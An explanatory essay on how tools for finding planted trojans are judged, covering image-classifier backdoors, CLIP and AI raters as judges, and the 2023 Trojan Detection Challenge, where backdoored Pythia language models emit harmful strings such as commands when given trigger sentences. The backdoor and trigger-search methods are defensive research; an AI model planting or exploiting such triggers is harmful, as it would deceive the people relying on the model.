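The rule for the inner-neuron tools has the opposite weakness. It lets one clear image decide the result, but CLIP may be most confident about an image it gets wrong. The tool then scores close to zero, even if the other nine images point to the trigger. The rule also makes these tools hard to compare with the other seven, which are scored on ten images rather than one. People saw ten images from every tool, so the human scores don't have this problem.

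A fairer test would have combined the evidence from all ten images before picking CLIP's answer, for example by averaging the similarities for each option and taking the option with the highest average. Applying that rule to all nine tools would have given CLIP one right or wrong answer per question, like a survey participant.

### Which tools did CLIP prefer?

An automated judge can recognise fewer triggers than people do and still be good enough for comparing tools, as long as it ranks them in the same order. For example, the order would not change if the judge gave every tool a third of its score with human judges. Casper and colleagues compared how well people and CLIP did on the test, but did not report whether the two ranked the tools in the same order.

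The published chart names the tools only beside the human results, so it is not certain which tool each of CLIP's nine rows refers to. The accompanying text implies that the rows follow the same order as the human results. If so, CLIP's averages are highest for the tools that helped people least, and the correlation between CLIP's averages and the human averages is −0.85. If the rows run in the opposite order, the correlation is 0.77.

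The individual scores fit the opposite order much better. For the sandwich trojan, at least 96% of people chose correctly with RFLA-Perturb, RFLA-Gen and SNAFUE. In the opposite order, CLIP's confidence for those three tools is 77%, 87% and 63%. Its confidence is also high for the two inner-neuron tools, with which few people recognised the sandwich, but those are the tools whose CLIP scores were based on a single image. In the order that the text implies, CLIP would have been 77% confident with Target Fourier, where 11% of people chose correctly, and 15% confident with RFLA-Perturb, where 99% did.

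This is an inference from the pattern of numbers, and only the original data could confirm it. If it is right, CLIP ranked the tools broadly as people did but recognised far fewer triggers. The correlation would be 0.89 among the seven tools for which CLIP's score averaged all ten images. Seven tools are too few for a precise estimate, and much of the correlation comes from the difference between two tools that clearly failed and five that worked at least some of the time. An automated judge that could only tell those two groups apart would help researchers discard bad tools, but not choose between good ones.

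Twelve trojans are also too few for people to rank similar tools reliably. RFLA-Perturb beat RFLA-Gen by 47% to 42%, but without the fork trojan, RFLA-Gen would have led by 45% to 43%. More participants would not help, because the uncertainty comes from the choice of trojans. An automated judge that ranked these two tools differently from people might still be right.

### The influence of the other seven options

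A multiple-choice score depends on the wrong options as well as on the images. Casper and colleagues chose moderately difficult alternatives, with colours or meanings similar to the trigger's, but the difficulty still varied. The alternatives to "donut" were muffin, cake, baguette, cupcake, danish, pie and croissant, so a viewer who saw only something round and baked had several plausible answers. None of the alternatives to "fork" has tines, so a comb or a rake on the list would have made that question harder. Averaged over the nine tools, people scored 44% on the fork and 28% on the donut, but the test doesn't show how much of that difference came from the images and how much from the alternatives.

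CLIP's confidence is just as sensitive. In the earlier example with a multiplier of 100, the correct option had a similarity of 0.30 and a confidence of 74%. If the tester replaced one of the seven alternatives with an option whose similarity was 0.31, the confidence would fall to

1 / (1 + exp(1) + 6 · exp(−3)) ≈ 0.25.

The synthesised image would be exactly the same.

Forced choice causes a further problem when the images show nothing recognisable. Some people saw plain grey images because the software for the inner-neuron tools sometimes failed, but they still had to choose an answer. Casper and colleagues suspect that people who saw unrecognisable images did not guess at random. TABOR's images looked essentially like noise, but the team suspects that for some style trojans the noise resembled the correct option more than the other options. TABOR averaged 27% on style trojans, the highest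 of any tool, and about half of its correct answers over the whole test came from them.

The results for the jaguar trojan support this suspicion. The team judged that TABOR and the two Fourier tools had failed, yet these three had the best scores on jaguar, between 28% and 35%. The other six tools scored between 1% and 22%. Perhaps a spotted coat looks more like speckled noise than the alternatives do. Viewers with nothing useful to look at may have chosen jaguar closer to 30% of the time than the 12.5% expected from random guessing, in which case a score of 30% is no evidence that a tool works.

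In 26 of the 108 combinations of tool and trojan, no more than 5% of people chose correctly. Random guessing would have produced about one such result, so in most of these cases the images must have pointed people towards a wrong option. Scores of 0% and 12.5% both count as failures in the test, but misleading images leave an engineer worse off than uninformative ones because they suggest a definite and false explanation.

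A control condition would help with both problems. The tester could run the same tool on a network without the trojan, show people those images with the same eight options, and measure how often they chose the trigger. Only the improvement over that rate would count as evidence that the tool works. The same correction would work for an automated judge, where the extra comparison would take almost no extra work.

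### A second attempt to leave people out

The study includes a small trial in which models describe images freely instead of choosing from a list. The team took five sets of SNAFUE images that had fooled another classifier. BLIP, a captioning model, described each image, and ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, summarised each set's captions in one sentence.

This worked for a set of cats and a set of small children. For a set of black and white birds, the summary mentioned birds but not their colouring, although the network had confused these images with killer whales. For a set of red and orange cars that the network had confused with fiddler crabs, it mentioned only vehicles. For images that shared a pattern of parallel lines, it gave no common theme. The procedure summarised the captions without access to the images, so it missed any visual detail the captions left out. Casper and colleagues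 considered people clearly better at the task. They used only five examples and judged the results themselves, so the trial is more an illustration than a measurement.

### The 2024 competition

For the following year's competition, the organisers kept the human survey rather than trying an automated judge again. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the contest's web page, listed a $4,000 prize for the best method that beat the 49% record. Entrants submitted ten images or texts for each of the twelve trojans, along with code to reproduce them, and the organisers then surveyed 100 contractors.

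Yun and colleagues won the contest and set a new record with RFLA-Gen2, a modified version of RFLA-Gen. A trojan can make a network confuse its target class with classes that look like the trigger, so they compared the trojaned network with a clean one and used the new confusions to select patches. They also identified all four of the contest's secret triggers with this method.

Moore and colleagues came second with FEUD, which estimates the trigger by optimisation, describes the estimate in words, and has an image generator redraw it using both. In their report on the contest, Casper and colleagues call FEUD's images the most realistic of the four entries. Nicolson's word lists came third, which shows that the survey can also test a tool that produces no images. Tagade and Rumbelow's Prototype Generation came fourth. It constrains the image very little to avoid adding structure that the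 network never learned, but this may make its pictures harder for people to recognise.

Two of the four methods, FEUD and Nicolson's TextCAVs, used CLIP as a component, so using CLIP as the judge could have favoured those two.

Across the 2023 study and the contest, several methods helped people find all the patch and natural-feature triggers, but the style trojans remained unsolved. Casper and colleagues suggest that current tools may be unable to show a style clearly, that crowdworkers may be unable to recognise a style as a trigger, or both. The survey can't distinguish these explanations because both lead to a wrong answer. Researchers could test this by showing participants real images in the trigger's style and asking the same question. If participants still answered wrongly, the tools would not be the cause.

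### No rerun with newer models

CLIP dates from 2021, and the model that summarised the captions is also long out of date. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the twelve-trojan test that uses a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) from 2025 or 2026 as the judge. People outperformed CLIP under one scoring rule, which is weak evidence that they would outperform current models.

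Researchers have continued to use human raters. *VITAL* (2025) introduced a way to synthesise images whose statistics inside the network match those of real images, and tested it with a user study alongside automatic measures. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) relied on crowdworkers for its main comparison. Neither paper tested an automated judge on planted trojans.

A rerun would take little work, because the human scores for all 108 combinations of tool and trojan are already public. A current model could look at the ten images together and choose one of the eight options, as the participants did. Repeating each question with the options in a different order would show whether their position affected the answer. The tester could then compare the model's choices with people's on each question, including those where people agreed on a wrong answer.

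The images and the names of the triggers have been online since 2023, so they may be in a newer model's training data. The contest's four secret triggers are now public too. A model that named the fork from a blurred patch might be repeating the published answer. Only a network with new, unpublished trojans would rule that out, and using one would mean paying for a new human survey.

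## Can image-similarity scores and AI raters predict human judgement?

CLIP did badly on a test with eight options and strange-looking images. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel built another automated judge that came much closer to people on the two-choice test, in which participants use reference images to pick the photograph that activates a unit more strongly. Its output, the Machine Interpretability Score, predicts how often people will answer correctly for a given unit. The predictions were so accurate that the data could hardly have revealed an improvement. But they tested the judge mostly with natural photographs, and on units without a planted feature.

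### From image similarities to a score

When Zimmermann and colleagues published their human dataset in 2023, they hoped that others would use it to build automated measures. They tested two simple predictors themselves, whether a unit's activation was concentrated in one part of the image and whether the unit responded to few images. Neither was meaningfully related to how well people understood the unit. The 2024 score comes from automating the participants' task rather than from such properties.

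Each task has nine positive reference images, which activate the unit strongly, nine negative ones, which activate it weakly, and the two query photographs to choose between. To build 20 tasks, the program takes the 200 ImageNet training photographs that activate the unit most and the 200 that activate it least. In each group of 200, the 180 most extreme become reference images and the other 20 become queries.

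The similarity measure DreamSim compares the images by passing each one through several vision networks and computing the cosine similarity between the resulting embeddings. Its developers fine-tuned these networks on people's judgements of how alike images are.

The program averages a query's similarity to the nine positive images, which gives s(q, E⁺), and to the nine negative images, which gives s(q, E⁻). It then computes one difference for each query:

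Δ⁺ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)

Δ⁻ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻).

Here q⁺ is the query that activates the unit strongly and q⁻ is the one that activates it weakly. The subtraction cancels anything that makes a query similar to both sets of references, such as a common background. The program answers correctly if Δ⁺ is larger than Δ⁻, even if both queries look more like the positive images than the negative ones.

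The last step turns the gap between the two differences into a probability of answering correctly:

p = σ((Δ⁺ − Δ⁻) / α), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and gives 0.5 when the gap is zero. The constant α controls how quickly p moves away from 0.5 as the gap grows. The unit's score is the average of p over the 20 tasks.

Suppose a unit responds to stripes. The strongly activating query shows a zebra, with an average similarity of 0.45 to the positive images and 0.25 to the negative ones. The other query shows a bowl of soup, with similarities of 0.22 and 0.30. Then Δ⁺ is 0.20, Δ⁻ is −0.08, and the gap is 0.28. With α = 0.16,

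p = σ(0.28 / 0.16) = σ(1.75) ≈ 0.85.

If the other 19 tasks gave the same result, the program would predict that people answer correctly 85% of the time for this unit.

The published formula and the one in an earlier workshop version, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), both multiply by α instead of dividing by it. Both give α as 0.16. A cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so the gap can't exceed 4, and the highest possible score would be σ(0.16 × 4), or about 0.65. Yet the same paper reports groups of units with an average score of 0.99. Dividing by α gives that score at a gap of about 0.74. The appendix doesn't mention the discrepancy, so division is an inference from the reported results. The printed formula would give 0.51 for the zebra task, which is close to chance.

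The team chose α using 5% of the units in the human dataset, so that the scores covered roughly the same range as people's. α is the only number in the formula they fitted to these data, so there is little room for overfitting.

### Agreement with people

Zimmermann and colleagues compared the score with the human scores in the 2023 dataset, each based on about 30 answers. The correlation was 0.80 for individual units and 0.98 when they averaged both scores over all the units in each model.

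A correlation of 0.80 is better than it looks, because the human scores are themselves uncertain. If people's true success rate for a unit is 80%, the result from 30 people has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) ≈ 0.07,

or seven percentage points. No judge can predict this random variation. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation any judge could reach in spite of it. To estimate the ceiling, the team treated each unit's recorded human score as its true success rate and simulated 30 new answers at that rate. They repeated this 1,000 times and arrived at a ceiling of 0.82.

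This ceiling is approximate. The recorded scores contain random variation, so the simulation starts with units that look more different than they really are, which makes the ceiling too high. The simulation also assumes that every answer for a unit is equally likely to be correct. If some of the unit's tasks are harder than others, real results vary less than simulated ones, which makes the ceiling too low. Either way, there is little room for improvement above 0.80, and the team notes that it may take more human answers to tell whether a later version of the score is better.

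They also tested predictions made in advance. Among the unrated units of GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, they picked the 42 with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. The high group averaged 0.99 in both models, while the low group averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in the ResNet-50. They then recruited 236 people on Mechanical Turk to do the usual task. People did best on the units predicted to be easy and worst on those predicted to be hard, with randomly chosen units in between, and the differences were statistically significant. The correlation between predicted and human scores was 0.85. Choosing units from both extremes tends to raise a correlation, so the score may not do better than 0.80 on a random sample. But the team made the predictions before they had human answers for these units, so they can't have fitted the score to those answers.

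Scoring every unit in a model takes less than an hour on average on one graphics processor, so the team could score more than 70 million units in 835 models. They found that models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have less interpretable units, with a correlation of about −0.5. They found no systematic difference between two designs of sparse autoencoder. Few researchers could afford to check such results with people, so the results depend on the score being accurate for models and tools on which nobody has validated it.

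### Why the choice of similarity measure matters

An earlier automated version of the test used LPIPS, the similarity formula that Denain and Steinhardt used in their audit. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) had a program find the positive reference image closest to each query and choose the query with the better match. They compared the program's choices with people's on units from four parts of a ResNet-50. The choices agreed only in the two earlier parts, with scores of up to 0.71 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

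Early layers of an image classifier tend to respond to simple patterns such as edges and colours, and later layers to more complex features such as whole objects. LPIPS compares images using a fairly simple classifier and may miss what two photographs of the same kind of object have in common. That would be a problem in a trojan test, where the trigger may be a fork photographed from any angle.

Zimmermann and colleagues also computed their own score with LPIPS and with DISTS, another older formula, in place of DreamSim:

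| Similarity measure | Correlation with people, averages per model | Correlation with people, individual units |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.98 | about 0.5 |
| DISTS | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| DreamSim | 0.98 | 0.80 |

The three measures look equally good on per-model averages but differ greatly on individual units. Each average covers dozens of units, so a judge's errors on single units largely cancel out. A high correlation between averages is therefore weak evidence that a judge is right about any particular feature. The trojan benchmark has only twelve triggers, so fewer errors would cancel, and a developer who wants to know whether a tool found a specific trigger, such as the fork, needs a judge that is right about that trigger.

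Agreeing more closely with people about fine visual detail may not make a network a better judge. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, studied sparse autoencoder features from a range of vision transformers. They showed people a picture of a feature, with maps of the important regions, and asked them to predict where in a new image the feature would be active. All the models agreed well with people on fine-grained similarity between images, but the degree of agreement did not predict how well people understood a model's features. Agreement on broader categories of meaning was a better predictor. The study tested the networks people were trying to understand, so applying its results to a network that acts as a judge is an extrapolation. Still, the results suggest testing whether the judge groups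 a blurred fork with other forks, as well as whether it detects small visual differences.

### Evidence on synthesised images

The main validation used natural photographs as reference images because people find these more helpful. In an appendix, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the comparison between models, using synthesised reference images instead. They kept the settings they had chosen for photographs, and the correlation with human results was 0.95. The queries were still photographs, so DreamSim had to match synthetic images to natural ones, much as a trojan test would require.

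However, the appendix doesn't give a correlation for individual units. With natural images, LPIPS reached 0.98 between models but did poorly on individual units, so the 0.95 correlation could also hide poor performance on individual units. There were also fewer models to compare, because the human study had no synthesised images for vision transformers. The result suggests that DreamSim may help compare how easy different models' synthesised images are to use, but it doesn't establish that DreamSim can judge an individual synthesised image as a person would.

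*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduces formulas that measure how clear a unit's concept is, how similar two concepts are, and whether a unit responds to several unrelated things. The formulas use only the images that represent the unit's concept. In a separate user study for each measure, they often outperformed the participants. A formula can outperform people only on a task whose right answer doesn't depend on their opinion. A formula that detects more than people do is useful for finding patterns in images, but it may overestimate how much people will understand.

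Validating one measure against human judgement does little to validate the others. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compares common scores for sparse autoencoders trained on vision models, including two designed to measure interpretability. Only three pairs of scores had more than a moderate correlation. With correlations this low, the scores can't all closely predict the same human judgement.

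### People and AI models as raters

A similarity formula needs reference images and queries, but a vision-language model can answer a question about a picture directly. In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues gave four people, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite the same rating task. The images represented 100 randomly chosen features from DINOv3, a large vision model. Three methods had produced them:

- MACO adjusts pixels directly to raise the feature's activation.
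- DiffExplainer searches for a prompt that makes an image generator produce activating images.
- EnergyDPS, which the team had developed, steers the image generator towards higher activation at each step, without a text prompt.

The team tuned the methods to reach similar activation, so none had an advantage simply from exciting the feature more. Raters saw four images from one method in a grid, without the method's name. They wrote a short description of what the images had in common and rated how clear it was. A 1 meant that they could not really see a shared concept, and a 4 that it was very clear. The AI models received the same images and scale. The average ratings were:

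| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Person 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Person 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Person 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| Average of the four people | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

All six raters put EnergyDPS first. GPT-5.4's ratings of MACO and EnergyDPS were within 0.1 of the human averages. Gemini rated MACO much higher than people did, and its ratings of the two methods differed by 0.52, compared with 0.86 for people.

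The human raters differed widely, though. Person 3 gave MACO the lowest possible rating for almost every feature, while Person 1 rated it higher than Gemini did. Without Person 3, the human average for MACO would be 2.35, much closer to Gemini's 2.57. Four people are too few to tell whether Gemini's ratings were too high or Person 3's were unusually low. The human averages in the paper's main results also differ slightly from those calculated from the individual ratings, and the paper doesn't explain why. The main results give 1.92 for MACO, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 2.92 for EnergyDPS, which puts DiffExplainer second, whereas the individual ratings put MACO second.

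The study reports averages over 100 features, so it can't show whether people and AI models found the same features clear. GPT-5.4 could have matched the human average while disagreeing with people about most individual grids.

The rating scale also rewards "visually informative images", which may favour methods that produce realistic pictures. Hiding the methods' names doesn't prevent this, because MACO's images often contain fine, noisy patterns that a rater can recognise. But realism alone did not determine the ratings. EnergyDPS and DiffExplainer scored almost the same (6.78 and 6.75) on NRQM, a formula that estimates image quality without comparing an image to an original, yet people and both AI models rated EnergyDPS much higher. In this comparison, the AI raters matched human judgement better than NRQM did.

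The team also measured how much the six raters' descriptions of each feature varied, using CLIP's text embeddings and giving more weight to descriptions with high clarity ratings. The descriptions varied least for EnergyDPS and most for MACO. But none of the features had a known correct description, so all six raters could agree and still be wrong.

### How consistently do models read images?

Neither AI rater was among the strongest models of late 2026, so a newer model might do better. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can easily answer. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

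The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, their average fell to 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbolic tasks. The exam uses questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these figures overstate how often a model would misread a typical picture. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 short-answer questions that people find easy, also reports consistent weaknesses in visual perception.

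Both benchmarks use clear questions about pictures that people can read easily. Synthesised images are often ambiguous even to people, so a model's accuracy on these benchmarks doesn't carry over directly to them. The results do show why one answer from an AI rater is not enough. A tester can repeat each question, rearrange the images and count how often the answer changes. Frequent changes would show that the model's answers are unreliable, but a model can also give the same wrong answer every time. Only a comparison with people's answers or with a known answer would catch that.

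### A clear picture of the wrong feature

Even if an automated judge predicted people's ratings perfectly, a tool could still get a high score for a clear picture of the wrong feature, because neither the Machine Interpretability Score nor the 2026 rating task accounts for the hidden trigger. The Machine Interpretability Score measures how well the reference images let someone predict a unit's response, and the rating task measures how clearly four images share a concept.

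The fork trojan shows how the Machine Interpretability Score could favour a tool that missed the planted fault. Suppose a tester treated the network's score for "cicada" as the unit and compared two tools. The photographs with the highest cicada scores would probably show cicadas, since the trojan works on fewer than a third of images with forks. A tool that drew insect wings would therefore score high, because its images would resemble the strongly activating query. A tool that drew a perfect fork would have found the fault, but its images might resemble neither query, which would put its score close to 0.5. An AI rater asked only about clarity might give both tools a 4.

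Zimmermann and colleagues followed a ResNet-50 through training and found that its average score was above chance even before training began, when the network had learned nothing. The untrained units depended strongly on colour, which makes some of their responses easy to predict. People could probably predict them too, so the score isn't necessarily wrong. But a unit can be easy to understand without revealing anything the network has learned.

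### Adding the trigger to the score

A tester who planted the trojan can build the trigger into the comparison. The positive reference images would be those that the tool produced for the trojaned network, and the negative ones those that it produced for a clean copy. The queries would be photographs of the trigger and of the alternatives that people saw in the survey. For each option i, the program would compute

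Δᵢ = s(oᵢ, E_trojan) − s(oᵢ, E_clean),

where oᵢ is a photograph of the option and the two E terms are the two sets of synthesised images. If the tool draws insect wings for both networks, these largely cancel, so features that "cicada" had before the poisoning count for little. As in CLIP's test, a softmax would turn these differences into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(Δᵢ / α) / Σⱼ exp(Δⱼ / α).

With two options, this is the same as the sigmoid formula above. The tester would average over many photographs of each option so that one unusual fork didn't decide the result.

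Suppose the images from the trojaned network have an average similarity of 0.30 to forks and 0.26 to each of the seven alternatives. For the clean network, the figures are 0.20 and 0.22. Then Δ is 0.10 for the fork and 0.04 for each alternative. With α = 0.16, the probability of choosing the fork is

1 / (1 + 7 · exp(−0.06 / 0.16)) ≈ 0.17.

With α = 0.02 it would be about 0.74, so α matters as much here as the multiplier did for CLIP. The value of 0.16 comes from a two-choice test with natural photographs. The tester would therefore need to fit a new α to human answers from trojan surveys, then check it on trojans left out of the fitting.

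The way the program combines a tool's images also needs testing. The Machine Interpretability Score averages the similarities, so one good picture would count for little, as it did in CLIP's test. Klindt and colleagues used the closest match instead, which would let one good picture determine the score but would also reward a chance resemblance. DreamSim compares whole images, and a fork may fill only a small part of a photograph, so the tester should probably crop the photographs to the object. Style triggers such as jaguar or wood grain have no object to crop, so the queries would have to be ordinary photographs redrawn in each style on the list.

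## Can a feature be checked by what it does instead of how it looks?

DreamSim, CLIP and human raters all judge a synthesised feature by its appearance. A tester with access to the network can instead run a functional test, which checks whether the feature causes the planted error. For some tools, a program can also check whether the tool marked the right part of an image or picked the trigger out of a large collection. But a feature can pass the functional test without resembling the real trigger. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, entrants found texts that set off nearly every trojan in a language model but were only about as similar to the real triggers as random sentences were.

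### The effect on fresh inputs

A functional test of an image patch usually reports a success rate. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, calculate it as

(share of photographs that get the target label with the patch) − (share that get it without the patch).

They paste each patch at random positions into 50 photographs. If the network labels 31 of the 50 photographs "cicada" with the patch and 1 without it, the success rate is 0.62 − 0.02 = 0.60. The photographs should be ones the tool didn't use to optimise the patch, since a patch optimised on a few images may work only on those. They should also be photographs on which the trojan can work. The green star trigger works only on wallets, so even the real star would score close to zero on random photographs.

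A patch can have a high success rate without exposing a fault in the network. Casper and colleagues ran SNAFUE, which searches natural images for ones that mislead a network, on 5,000 pairs of similar classes in an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Of the 50,000 patches it returned, 6.9% produced the target label at least half the time. The rate was 10.4% for patches cut from the middle of photographs of the target class and screened in the same way. It is hardly a fault if a piece of a cicada photograph makes a network output "cicada". SNAFUE therefore drops any picture for which the network already ranks the target among its ten most likely classes, but some pictures that closely resemble the target still get through. For example, a search for patches that turn a hippopotamus into an Indian elephant returned pictures of African elephants.

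The same problem occurs with text. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and planted a trojan with the trigger "Tell me seriously." Adding this phrase to a negative review made the model call it positive every time. They then ranked about 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by their effect alone. Each token's score was the average probability of "negative" minus that of "positive" when the token was appended to negative reviews, so a low score means a strong push towards "positive". "Effective" came first with 0.241. "Seriously" scored 0.798 and came 830th, behind hundreds of tokens that included ordinary words of praise. The full trigger did not rank highly among three-token phrases either.

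Li and colleagues improved the ranking by penalising tokens that change the model's internal activity in the same direction as a genuinely positive review. "Seriously" rose to second place and "Effective" fell to 2,354th. A functional test can therefore come much closer to the trigger if it discounts effects that the target's ordinary features explain.

### Marking the trigger's place in an image

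Heatmap tools allow a different check. A tester who has pasted the trigger into an image knows which pixels the heatmap should mark.

Casper and colleagues applied this check to 16 such tools in the benchmark that includes the fork trojan. They pasted the four patch triggers into 100 photographs and made a mask for each image, with 1 for each patch pixel and 0 for every other pixel. They scored each tool by the pixel-by-pixel correlation between its map and the mask. A patch 64 pixels wide fills about 8% of an image 224 pixels wide. For a patch that size, a map would score 0.69 if it marked exactly half of the patch and nothing else, and 0.67 if it marked the whole patch and an equally large area elsewhere.

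For comparison, the team also scored an edge detector, which outlines contours without using the network. Only occlusion consistently beat it on both networks tested. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and records how much the class score changes. Five other tools did somewhat better than the edge detector on average, and the remaining ten did not. Casper and colleagues caution that occlusion is known to work poorly on very small features, very large ones, and groups of features that act together, so its success on these patches may not carry over to other faults.

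Lin, Lee and Celik (2021) point out in *What Do You See?* that a network may rely on only part of a trigger. A map that marks just that part is correct but loses points for missing the rest. They therefore combined the location check with a functional one. They drew a box around the area the tool had marked, replaced the pixels inside it with those of the original photograph, and ran the network again. The recovering rate is the share of images that returned to their correct label.

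The recovering rate can't replace the overlap score, because a box around the entire image would restore the photograph completely and get a high rate. Lin and colleagues also computed intersection over union, which would be only 0.08 for such a box if the trigger were a 64-pixel patch in a 224-pixel image. They tested seven heatmap methods on 36 networks with trojans of various shapes, colours, textures and sizes, and only one method could reveal the whole trigger region.

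Location checks don't apply to style trojans, which change the whole image, or to synthesised features, which have no correct position. They also require an image containing the trigger, whereas feature synthesis is for engineers who don't have one.

### Picking the trigger out of a pool

SNAFUE selects its images from a pool, so a tester can add the real trigger to the pool and see whether the tool returns it. Casper and colleagues did this with the four patch triggers, and SNAFUE returned the correct patch among its top ten images for two of them. This is far better than chance, because the pool held roughly a quarter of a million images and ten random picks would include a particular trigger about once in 25,000 attempts. But SNAFUE missed the other two, even though all four triggers work on at least 92% of validation images.

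SNAFUE's misses probably arose before its final test. The method first synthesises ten patches that cause the error, then finds the 300 pictures that the network represents most similarly. It removes those that the network already associates with the target class, tests the rest on photographs, and keeps the ten that raise the target's probability most. A trigger that reached that test would probably have passed, because the triggers work so well.

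The misses therefore probably happened earlier. The synthesised patches may not have resembled the trigger closely enough inside the network, or the filter may have removed a correct answer. For example, the smiley emoji makes the network label any image "bullfrog", so the network may also give that label to the emoji alone. SNAFUE would then discard the emoji as an ordinary bullfrog picture, and the retrieval score would be low even if the synthesised patches were good.

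A program can score exact retrieval by comparing files, but this check gives no credit for near misses. Ten photographs of other clownfish would score zero, although anyone who saw them could name the trigger. The check also excludes tools that generate images from scratch, because a new image is never identical to the trigger. Exact matching suits text better, because a language model has a fixed vocabulary and a tool can in principle reproduce a trigger exactly.

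### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

The challenge was a public contest to recover text triggers. The organisers planted 1,000 trojans in each of two versions of the openly available language model Pythia, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each trojan paired a harmless-looking sentence, the trigger, with a harmful string, the target, such as a computer command. Each of the 100 targets had ten triggers. Entrants received the model with the trojans, the original model, all 100 targets, and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the triggers for the other 80.

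Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the two scores. Both use BLEU, a formula from machine translation that measures how many words and short word sequences one text shares with another:

BLEU = BP · exp(Σₙ wₙ · log pₙ).

Here pₙ is the share of the candidate text's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference text, and the weights wₙ are normally equal and add up to one. The longest sequences usually have four words. BP penalises candidates shorter than the reference and equals 1 otherwise. An exact copy of the reference scores 1.

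Recall is the resemblance test. For each true trigger y of a target, the program finds the closest of the entrant's predictions x and records its BLEU score. It then averages over the set Y of true triggers for that target:

recall = (1/|Y|) · Σ_y max_x BLEU(x, y).

The reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) is the functional test. The program feeds each prediction to the model and computes the BLEU score between the model's output and the target string. REASR is the average of these scores over all targets.

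Suppose a target has two true triggers, "the red kettle sings at noon" and "my uncle paints small boats". A tool predicts "the red kettle sings at dawn" and "kettle zx noon noon qv". To keep the sums short, let BLEU count only single words and pairs. The first prediction shares five of its six words and four of its five pairs with the first trigger, which gives

√(5/6 × 4/5) ≈ 0.82.

The second prediction shares two words with that trigger but no pairs, so its BLEU score is 0. Neither prediction has a word in common with the second trigger. Recall is therefore

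(0.82 + 0) / 2 = 0.41.

Suppose that the near copy doesn't set off the trojan and the model continues with unrelated text, while the gibberish makes it print the target exactly. REASR is then (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.50. All of this score comes from the gibberish, which added nothing to recall, while the near copy accounted for all the recall. If both predictions had been gibberish that made the model print the target, REASR would have been 1 and recall 0.

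The contest results came close to this last case. The table gives the scores that Maloyan and colleagues report. The first five rows are published methods of searching for text that makes a model produce a given output.

| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, published code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
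| GCG, winning team's version | 0.167 | 0.987 |

Most participants reached a REASR close to 1, some with simple search methods, but no one got a recall above 0.17. According to Maloyan and colleagues, random sentences in the style of the known triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17 because some of their words match by chance. Maloyan (2026) puts this baseline at about 0.14 in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*. By either figure, the best entry recovered hardly more of the triggers than a guess would have.

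The two scores also varied almost independently. UAT had a REASR of 0.03 and the winning entry had 0.99, but their recall was similar, at 0.13 and 0.17. ARCA had the highest REASR of the five published methods and the lowest recall.

The organisers ranked entries by the average of recall and REASR, and the winner scored 0.58. An entry with zero recall could have scored 0.50 by setting off every trojan with gibberish, without any knowledge of the planted triggers.

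### Why so many wrong texts worked

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can take about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token texts as input. If only one in 10³⁰ of them made the model print a particular target, 10¹⁷ texts would still work, and the organisers planted only ten. A search that stops at the first working text will therefore almost certainly find one that nobody planted. Maloyan's thesis likewise attributes the gap between the two scores to the number of possible triggers, and suggests that it may grow with model size.

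For most of the true triggers, a similar trigger worked better. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) showed this in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, after winning the track for the smaller model. They started their search program from each true trigger and had it look for small changes that made the target more probable. It found such changes and moved away from about two thirds of the triggers in the final models, and from more than 94% in the models from the contest's development phase. The organisers had given the final models extra training to make unplanted triggers harder to find, which probably explains the difference.

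So a tool that optimises only for effect can move away from the true trigger even when it starts there. Better optimisation would not help, because the true trigger often isn't the optimum. Straznickas and colleagues tried several changes to the objective to favour the planted triggers, but none worked.

### Failure of the tool or discovery?

Under the contest's answer key, a trigger that nobody planted counts as a miss, which is right for some purposes. An engineer may want to know which sentence an attacker will use. They can't learn that from a string of gibberish that produces the same harmful command, and if they blocked the gibberish, the attacker's sentence would still work. The gibberish is also little help in understanding what the network has learned, because nobody can tell which other texts would have the same effect.

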